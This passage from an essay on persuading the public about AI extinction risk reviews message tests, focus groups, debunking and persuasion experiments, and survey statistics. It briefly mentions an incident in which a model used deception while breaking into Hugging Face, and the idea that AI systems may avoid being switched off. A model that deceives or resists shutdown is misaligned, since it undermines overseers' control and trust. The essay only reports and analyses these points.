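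The wording of a single message can also change the result for its theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored so badly that leaving it out raised the theme's average to about zero. Like the mental health theme, the extinction theme had only three messages, and better ones might have scored higher. In *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight*, Anat Shenker-Osorio, who advises left-leaning campaigns on messaging, makes the broader complaint that researchers get reactions only to the advertisements they produce, in artificial settings, while in real life people form their opinions through friends, family and repetition.

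Jobs was the highest-scoring theme. In focus groups, however, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children may therefore be a better choice for a petition.

Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and his co-authors include people from a campaign agency and a think tank. They had argued for putting nearer harms first before they ran the test, so a repeat by researchers who expect a different result would be valuable. Those researchers should randomly assign each person one message to read, then count how many people sign a real petition.

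### Engagious' focus groups

The consultancy Engagious tested longer scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, the first on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial while they listen to show their reactions.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round people supported six policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

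Between the rounds, the full story of the break-in at Hugging Face came out. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the break-in, including the model's use of deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

Engagious recommends a script that starts with current problems (jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy), then moves to the Hugging Face incident as an emerging problem, then to future catastrophes, and finally to the rules that would help. Trippenbach and colleagues compared isolated messages, whereas Engagious suggests using nearer harms to get people to listen to warnings about catastrophic risk a few minutes later. An advocate could do this without hiding the larger concern.

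The evidence for this order is weak, however. The summary omits the number of participants, the dial scores, and any client or funder, so readers can't judge whether the sponsor wanted a particular answer. Engagious also changed several other things between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better, and it added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Either change could have made the second script more persuasive. The summary also describes no group that heard about extinction first, so it can't show that starting with jobs is better.

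Focus groups are also small by design. Engagious runs monthly online groups with voters who switched from Biden to Trump. In *Even as anxieties grow under Trump* (2026), which covers two groups with 12 voters altogether, NPR warns that the numbers are not a scientific poll. In *5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters*, Lopez, Liasson and colleagues (2026) list broad concern about AI and data centres among the lessons of the monthly groups. That concern fits the start of the recommended script, but it doesn't show whether people follow the script to the end.

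The finding about the incident is still plausible, because an example makes an unfamiliar danger easier to imagine. An advocate who cites the incident should expect Kaplan's reply that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and told the model to attempt attacks. Including those facts would make the story less horrifying, and perhaps less persuasive, but onlookers who first hear them from a critic may distrust everything else the advocate said.

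Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI's benefits and reports that people didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, though critics of AI risk might have written a more convincing script.

Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. MIRI's request for a worldwide halt may therefore address an objection to domestic rules, even though it sounds more radical. Conservatives in general preferred specific measures to "more regulation", which is another reason to say exactly what one wants.

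### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics who put present harms first would call MIRI's approach a distraction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited online. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, or to read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not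 style.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. After the extinction headlines, people thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect on their ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms after extinction headlines | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
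|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The labels in the table reflect a correction for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, since testing many makes chance findings more likely. The drop of 0.42 is the only figure that supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction, and the third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce it. If extinction headlines reliably made people care less about bias or lost jobs, the table should show more drops.

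People in all the groups also still considered present harms more likely than a catastrophe. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or". People gave existential risks and present harms about the same rating for impact if they happened. This is puzzling, because anyone who took extinction literally would presumably rate its impact far higher. Many participants may have been thinking of something less than the end of humanity.

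The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. Critics such as those Bristow and colleagues describe were mostly worried about regulators and funders, who have to choose how to spend limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, makes the same distinction, contrasting Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. An advocate can therefore cite the experiments against the claim that extinction talk makes the public care less about nearer harms, but not against the claim that it diverts research funding.

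The results also give limited help to the gradual approach. Its supporters need to know whether people who start out worried about jobs become more open to the extinction claim, but the published article mostly examines the effect of the extinction headlines.

### Leading with a concern one holds less strongly

One campaigner came to favour putting extinction first after trying to start with nearer harms. During about a year at PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, the campaigner expected people who joined for any reason to accept the extinction argument eventually, just as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with about 80,000 members, to share its material, but got no response. Media campaigns about copyright attracted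 little attention.

The campaigner now thinks extinction should be prominent in everything such a group does, even when a protest is about something else. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments it made at a summit in Seoul, the signs, speeches and a comic sketch all gave extinction as a main reason to care. A newcomer to the discussion, who had recommended starting with jobs and deepfakes, said this had shifted their view slightly.

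This is one person's account of a few campaigns, and the campaigner doesn't know why the approach failed. Artists angry about copyright may have had no interest in a pause. But the account is evidence on whether people who respond to a nearer harm will do anything for an organisation whose main concern is different, which neither Seismic nor Engagious tested.

Leading with nearer harms can also be deceptive. An advocate who cares mainly about extinction but talks about jobs only because jobs are popular gives listeners a false belief about what the advocate wants, even if every sentence is true. People who join a campaign to protect children and then discover that its leaders want to stop AI development worldwide may reasonably feel they were recruited under false pretences. A critic could also quote the strategy, since Trippenbach and colleagues published theirs.

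Choosing a starting point isn't always deceptive, because every speaker leaves something for later. A doctor may talk to a smoker about breathlessness before mentioning cancer. The choice becomes misleading when the speaker would be embarrassed if the listener learned the reason for it. An advocate can avoid this by mentioning the main concern early on, for example by saying, "I worry about what chatbots do to teenagers, and I worry even more about where this technology is going." This is quite close to Engagious' script and breaks none of MIRI's rules, if the advocate really does worry about teenagers.

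Describing nearer harms raises a similar problem. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". They base this on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They acknowledge that this can lead people to overestimate how often chatbots contribute to suicides. The stories may well be persuasive, but an advocate who relies on that error makes people's beliefs less accurate. The advocate can tell the story and also say how rare such cases are, or that nobody knows how rare they are.

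Talking plainly about extinction can also mislead. An advocate who thinks the risk is 5% but uses MIRI's language because it sounds braver is overstating their own estimate, and should say "a one in twenty chance" instead.

### Who should deliver the message

The executives' warnings didn't persuade conservatives, which is a problem for one of Soares's suggestions. He advises advocates to ask a dismissive person what they know that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers don't. Engagious' summary doesn't explain why the warnings failed, but one reason may be that the executives sell the product they were warning about. An advocate speaking to conservatives might do better to leave out the company heads and name scientists with nothing to sell, although the groups didn't test this.

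National security officials could also be effective messengers. MIRI hopes to reach policy advisers with experience in that field, and Soares was surprised by how many of those he approached praised the book. In the Seismic test, Trump voters responded more than others to messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also suggests that people might listen to a former general when they would not listen to a computer scientist. Nobody has tested this by having both deliver the same message.

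MIRI also wants to rely less on Yudkowsky. It wrote in its 2024 strategy that his time and energy already limit what it can do, and that it would invest heavily in another spokesperson if it found the right one. After the book came out, MIRI advertised for more communications staff and promised "ambitious experimentation" in 2026. A wider range of speakers might also answer the complaint that a small group of similar people claims to speak for humanity.

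Sherman wants "regular people" to talk to their own communities, because advocates from San Francisco sound like foreigners to everyone else. Research on elections supports him to some extent. Trippenbach and colleagues cite work from the 1940s onwards which found that opinion leaders influence the voters who know them more than the media does directly. Akshyae Singh runs an eight-week programme that trains YouTube, TikTok and Instagram creators to explain AI risk. He says he can explain the danger to his own parents, and that specialists make it sound more complicated than it is.

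Speakers who are ordinary people can still lose credibility. CAIS hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

Regular people can also lead with nearer harms more honestly than professional advocates can. A call-centre worker who mainly fears losing her job does not mislead anyone by starting there, and neither does a parent who mainly worries about chatbots. But Leicht fears this outcome, because most of these speakers will have no particular reason to mention extinction, and the advocates who recruited them will have to raise it themselves.

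## Persuading people who already reject the claim

People who have never thought about whether AI could cause human extinction mostly lack information, so one clear explanation may be enough to give them a view. Those who firmly reject the claim have already heard it. They have their own reasons and know the usual replies, and many of them, like LeCun, would lose face by changing their minds.

Researchers who study replies to misinformation often leave out people who already reject the claim. Schmid and colleagues didn't recruit science deniers for their televised discussions because they thought deniers were so unwilling to change their minds that the test would probably fail. Even in the sympathetic Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, self-described experts were the least likely to change their views. The way to persuade people who reject a claim depends partly on why they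 reject it, and psychologists disagree about the reasons.

### Group loyalty or prior belief

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people often judge evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their own group. He calls this identity-protective cognition. It can be sensible for the individual, because a person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate but may lose them friends if their group disagrees.

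In 2012 Kahan and his colleagues published a survey of 1,540 American adults on the danger of climate change. Those who scored best on science and numeracy were the most divided along cultural lines. This is evidence against the idea that people doubted the danger because they didn't understand the science, since the best scorers should then have agreed most.

A later experiment gave 1,111 adults a small table of numbers that is easy to misread. Some were told that it showed whether a skin cream helped a rash, and others that it showed whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table correctly more often than others, whatever their politics. With the handgun table, they had a clear advantage only when the correct answer suited their side. If people reason about AI risk the same way, teaching a clever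 person who rejects the claim more about misalignment might only help them find fault with it.

Kahan's critics, including Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, argue that such experiments can't separate loyalty from prior belief. Someone who thinks, from everything they have read, that gun bans reduce crime has good reason to look twice at a table suggesting the opposite, and would do so even if their friends didn't care. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand looked for Kahan's pattern in a large representative sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

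The two accounts call for different replies. If a rejecter's other beliefs make the claim look implausible, an advocate should find out which beliefs and bring evidence about them. If loyalty is the obstacle, the evidence may matter less than whether it comes from someone on the rejecter's own side. Loyalty is probably a weaker obstacle for AI risk than for guns or climate, since many liberals and many conservatives are worried, although YouGov's figures suggest that a gap has opened between the two groups. Kahan's account also applies to advocates, since someone whose job and friends are in AI safety would have something to lose by concluding that the risk is tiny.

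### What became of the backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published experiments in which students read mock news articles, some of which included a correction. In the first, 130 students read about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no such weapons before the invasion became more likely to believe that it did. In the second, 197 students took part, and some read a correction of the claim that George W. Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue. Among conservatives, 67% of those who read the correction believed the claim, compared with 36% of those who didn't. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. When they tested the Iraq correction again, it didn't backfire among conservatives in general.

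Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and no correction backfired by strengthening the false belief it was meant to correct. They chose polarised issues, where backfire seemed most likely. Their tests were much larger than the earlier work that had led many people to conclude that facts are useless against firm beliefs.

Nyhan and Reifler later worked with Wood and Porter to test fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 presidential campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate after they read a fact-check, but their opinion of Trump didn't change. In 2021 Nyhan wrote that backfire doesn't explain why political misperceptions last. He argued that corrections usually work, but that their effects fade and people keep hearing the false claim from politicians and media they trust.

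The effects of fact-checks last longer in some studies than in others. Porter and Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. John Carey and colleagues tested fact-checks about Covid in the United States, Britain and Canada and found that the effects had disappeared by later rounds of the survey.

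Advocates therefore have little reason to fear that a reply will harden rejecters' views, and Schmid and Betsch's rebuttal experiments found no backfire either. A reply is more likely to disappoint by correcting one belief without changing the person's overall view. For example, someone who says that no serious scientist worries about AI may accept that Hinton does but still think he is wrong.

### Canvassers on the doorstep

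A standard correction is the same for everyone, so it may answer an argument that a particular person doesn't hold. A conversation can avoid this problem. In a 2016 study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters in South Florida for about ten minutes each. The canvassers talked with some voters about discrimination against transgender people and asked them to remember a time when somebody had judged them for being different. They talked with the others about recycling. The first group became warmer towards transgender people and more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after seeing arguments against the law.

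In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three more field experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In one of them, canvassers talked with voters about unauthorised immigrants. Arguments alone didn't change voters' attitudes, but attitudes improved slightly when canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging. The improvement lasted at least four months.

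These results seem to favour stories over evidence, but they concern attitudes towards groups of people, and a voter can become kinder to immigrants without learning any new fact about them. People who reject the extinction claim do so mostly because of what they believe about how machines will behave, so experiments on factual beliefs may be a better guide.

### AI against conspiracy theories

Many researchers had assumed that evidence could not change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. The review *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* found that exercises prompting analytical thinking had small effects. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that the counterevidence in earlier attempts had been too general. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, they asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they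 believed and the evidence that convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about a neutral subject.

Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group, which argued with the AI, than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they no longer believed the theory, compared with 2% of the control group. Most of the treatment group still believed it but were less sure. People who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world moved by only about 6 points.

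In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers and still show a reduction in belief of about 20%. The point estimates above predate the correction and may shift slightly. Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, which is stronger support than a reanalysis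 by the original team.

The same three researchers then tested what makes the conversations work. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 believers, in which they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first experiment, the ordinary version reduced belief by 10.9 points. Belief fell by 9.1 points when the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 when they presented the exchange as a debate. Neither result differed reliably from the ordinary version's, although the experiment could not have detected a loss smaller than about 6 or 7 points. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the reduction shrank to 3.8 points.

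In the second experiment, a single written message that answered the person's own reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something irrelevant. This is encouraging for advocates who would rather write one careful email than have a long conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans could do about as well as the AI if they had comparable evidence ready, and other work fits that idea. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect holds even when people think the AI is human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots succeed despite seeming to be machines.

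*Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) tested three approaches on 813 people in Hungary. Rational arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and so did ridiculing the people who hold them. Asking for empathy with the targets of the theories had no effect. But the sample represented the general public, so the experiment shows how ridicule affects a general audience, many of whom may never have held the belief, and not how it affects committed believers.

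### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared AI with people who persuade in competitions or for a living. The study, supported by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether the persuader was human.

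The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, which was 4.6 points less than the AI. Professional canvassers moved it 6.9 points, which was 5.9 less than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

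Speed explains much of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more checkable factual claims changed more minds, whether they were human or AI. The human persuaders said they relied mainly on stories, values or careful listening in most conversations, but these were no more persuasive than the ones built on information.

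The follow-up surveys show a much larger difference between these studies than the immediate results do.

| Study and subject | People | Effect soon afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and Kalla, transgender people | 501 voters | About 10 points warmer on a 100-point scale | Lasted at least 3 months |
| Kalla and Broockman, immigrants | Part of 6,869 voters | About 0.08 standard deviations with stories, none with arguments alone | Lasted at least 4 months |
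| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 2,044 believers after correction | 12 to 17 points less belief than the control group | No detectable fading after 2 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI on UK policy | 2,782 people who answered again | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, humans on UK policy | The same follow-up | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to detect |

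*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg also led, falls in between, with 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with the AI remaining after a month.

People who give up a conspiracy theory may stay persuaded because the specific evidence they relied on has been refuted and they seldom hear the theory defended again. On policy questions, people keep hearing new arguments from both sides. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, opinions on AI risk will probably behave like opinions on policy, because the subject is in the news every week and the critics are famous. Someone an advocate persuades may therefore no longer agree six months later.

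### Whether the results carry over to AI risk

None of these one-to-one experiments was about AI risk. In most of the debunking research, the researchers knew that the beliefs they were correcting were almost all false. An AI arguing against a moon landing hoax can draw on decades of refutations, but advocates lack that advantage because nobody can look up whether superintelligence will kill people. The median expert's estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%, so a critic who says 1% is closer to that median than an advocate who says 25%.

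The comparison with science denial works better for the factual claims that critics use to support their position. "No serious scientist believes this" and "a program can only do what its makers intended" are both false, and evidence about corrections applies to them fairly directly. An advocate can correct them and then acknowledge that the larger question remains a matter of judgement.

Persuading people also doesn't show that a speaker is right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it argued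 for the theory. These participants started near the middle of the scale, like undecided onlookers, and a confident speaker could push them either way.

Arguing against a conspiracy theory did produce more very large changes in belief, with 16% of people moving 40 points or more, compared with 7% when the AI argued for it. Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but left it roughly as effective at debunking them. But people are poor at noticing falsehoods for themselves. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

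Both sides may be tempted to misuse that finding. An advocate could persuade more people by piling up claims about AI, including doubtful ones, and a critic could do the same with reasons for calm. Using the technique honestly takes longer, because it requires preparing sound evidence for each common objection and then using only what is relevant to the person's own objection.

Another reason for caution is that the participants were paid volunteers who agreed to discuss their views with a stranger, and their answers were private. A columnist who has mocked AI risk for years would probably not sit through the conversation, so the results are more relevant to the columnist's readers.

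The procedure in these experiments is still worth copying. The AI began with the reasons the person had written down rather than its own best argument, as an advocate does when looking for a crux. The experiments also suggest that an advocate can openly say she hopes to change someone's mind without losing much of the effect.

### People who changed their minds

Individual cases show what some well-known people think changed their minds, though they can't show which method works best. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

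He explained the change to *MIT Technology Review*. Language models have far fewer connections than a human brain yet know far more than any one person, so he began to suspect that they have a better way of learning than the brain. Copies of a model can also share what each learns, which people can only do slowly, by talking. Both points are about what AI can do, and once he believed that such machines might be near, he thought people could lose control of them.

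Hofstadter is a clearer example of a sceptic who changed his mind, because his earlier view is on record. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 produced nonsense when he and a colleague asked it absurd questions. For example, it gave them a world record for walking across the English Channel. About a year later he said in a podcast interview that AI terrified him. He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come near the human mind, and he described losing that belief as traumatic. He attributed the change to the systems' progress, not to anything an advocate had said to him.

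Evidence of what AI can do changed Hinton's and Hofstadter's minds because they had doubted its abilities. The same progress did not alarm Pinker, whose main doubt is about a machine's motives.

Alexander Turner, an AI researcher less well known than these three, has moved in the other direction on a central argument. He was the lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which gave mathematical support to instrumental convergence. It proves that in many environments the best strategy for most goals involves keeping one's options open, for example by avoiding being switched off. In later essays, including *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner argued that advocates lean too heavily on this kind of reasoning, because the theorems describe perfect strategies and training doesn't produce those. He also thinks that the reward signal in training shapes a system's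 habits without becoming its goal. He still worries that catastrophe could come from people turning AI into agents and ordering them to carry out large projects.

Turner's reasons are technical, and an advocate who relies on instrumental convergence should have an answer to them. The obvious reply is that a system doesn't need a perfect strategy to resist being switched off, and the two sides could test this claim with experiments on real systems.

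These are all self-reports, and people often misjudge why they believe things. Hinton's and Hofstadter's reversals made news because they were dramatic, so quieter changes are probably missing from the record. Hanania, who became less worried after talking to Pinker and Hanson, credits conversation most directly.

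## Measuring whether minds changed

Hofstadter knew that his view of AI had changed, though he may have been wrong about why. Most people who hear a talk or read an article change their minds slightly or not at all, and they may not notice. Researchers can ask them the same question before and after, but people's answers change for many reasons besides the message, so small effects are hard to distinguish from noise.

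### Ten arguments and some music

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, polled about 570 Americans. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the four polls, the main one with 500 people. Respondents first gave their p(doom), which the polls described as the probability that very advanced AI makes humanity go extinct or lose much of its power. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again.

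Ten of the arguments were real ones that AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out. The eleventh was a control with the same introduction as the others, which announced an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

| Argument | What it claims | Effect on p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI could give some people the power to choose a future that others find catastrophic | Among the largest rises |
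| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them | Among the largest rises |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | Among the largest rises |
| Second species | AI will dominate us as we dominate other animals | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable systems will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | Middle |
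| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand over most decisions because AI makes them better | Middle |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands the mechanisms inside these systems | Near the bottom |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that harms everyone | Near the bottom |
| Large impacts | Large effects bring large risks | Near the bottom |
| Music (control) | AI might contribute a lot to making music | Third from the bottom |
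| Expert opinion | Typical experts see a 0.4% to 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Bottom |

In the main round, 20% of people raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Among those who read a real argument, the mean rose by about 1.3 points. A few people could account for that rise, since a dozen of these readers raising their answers by 50 points would have had about the same effect, even if nobody else had moved.

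The control did poorly at raising p(doom), as it should have, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Some of them may have meant that it was a good argument about music. One respondent gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%. Such ratings are a poor guide to whether a message changes minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that the perceived and actual effects of messages are rarely correlated. According to *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, earlier research has often found the two associated, but making people like a message more doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. Either way, this is another reason for caution about Seismic's ranking.

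The poor result for expert opinion surprised AI Impacts, because advocates often appeal to experts. A reader offered a good explanation. The respondents' p(doom) averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, and they read that experts say 5% or less, so those who trusted the experts had a reason to lower their estimates. Advocates who quote the median expert should expect this, and lowering an estimate of 24% in response is arguably sensible.

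The answer format also mattered. People who answered with a slider moved much more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who chose from buttons showing ranges gave substantially lower answers from the start. AI Impacts suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. So p(doom) figures from different surveys may not be comparable, even if the questions are worded identically.

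In the first round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Under the second species argument, for example, it noted that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't dominated them. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Without the counterarguments, answers rose overall. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments explain the reversal, and that explanation fits O'Keefe's finding on unanswered objections. But it didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed. A reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would be an easy follow-up.

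### Telling an effect from noise

A sign test is a simple way to check whether more people moved up than chance would explain. It ignores people who gave the same answer twice and treats everyone else as a coin toss. In the main round, 20% and 15% of 500 people make roughly 100 moves up and 75 down. If the arguments had no effect, and each of these 175 people was equally likely to move either way, we would expect 87.5 moves up. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually pushes the count from that figure, is half the square root of 175, or about 6.6. The result is therefore

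z = (100 − 87.5) / 6.6 ≈ 1.9

standard deviations above what we would expect. Coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if that probability is below 5%, which requires a z of at least 1.96, so the main round falls just short. This doesn't show that the arguments had no effect. It means that 500 people were too few to distinguish a small effect from none.

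Only 28 people moved in the first round, but their split of 21 to 7 was much more uneven. Tossing a coin 28 times would give a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

The ranking of the arguments is much less reliable than either result. If the 500 people were spread evenly, about 45 read each argument and about 16 of those moved. By luck alone, at least 11 of the 16 moves would be upward for roughly one argument in ten, so with eleven arguments we should expect about one to look successful even if none worked. The human non-alignment argument may really be better than the one about black boxes, but the order could easily change if the study were repeated.

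Before running a test, researchers can calculate how many people they need. Suppose about half of an audience agrees with a statement, and an organiser wants to know whether a talk raises that share by three points, about the size of the swing in the Munk vote. With one group that hears the talk and one that doesn't, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

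The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference if there is one. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

| Difference to detect | People per group, asked once | People per group, asked before and after |
|---|---|---|
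| 3 points | 4,400 | 1,600 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 560 |
| 10 points | 390 | 140 |
| 20 points | 100 | 35 |

Asking people beforehand helps because opinions differ much more between people than within one person over an evening. The right-hand column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two answers, which cuts the number of respondents needed to 36% of what it would be without the first question. This only works if the organiser matches each person's two answers, as the Harvard survey did.

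### What a control group rules out

A control group separates the effect of a message from other influences, such as the day's news. The choice of control determines what the test measures. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports experiments on Covid messages in which all four messages that were compared with no message made people more willing to follow health advice. None of the four consistently did better than a standard public health message. An advocate who compares a talk on extinction with no talk would learn whether it has an effect, but not whether any competent talk about AI would do as much.

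The same research shows why a single positive result isn't enough. An appeal to reciprocity beat the control in one experiment but had no significant effect when the researchers repeated the experiment about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions. They suggest that the earlier result was a false positive, or that Americans had made up their minds about the pandemic in the meantime.

A control group doesn't remove the pressure to please the speaker. People who have just listened to an advocate for an hour may feel they ought to agree, while a control group that watched a film about gardening won't. The difference between the two groups can therefore reflect politeness as well as persuasion. Having someone other than the speaker ask the questions helps reduce this effect.

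Measuring again months later also helps, because by then people have little reason to be polite to the speaker. In their study comparing AI with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting five to ten months are hard to explain by people telling researchers what they thought they wanted to hear. This argument supports the result for AI but not the one for human persuaders, whose effect had faded too far to detect.

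A follow-up after a few weeks can also show how much of an effect lasts. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to watch a three-minute video of a teacher who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, discuss the subject with a chatbot, or watch an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. About a third of the participants didn't answer the second survey, which is normal, but researchers have to check whether the people who left differed between the groups.

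### Opinions and signatures

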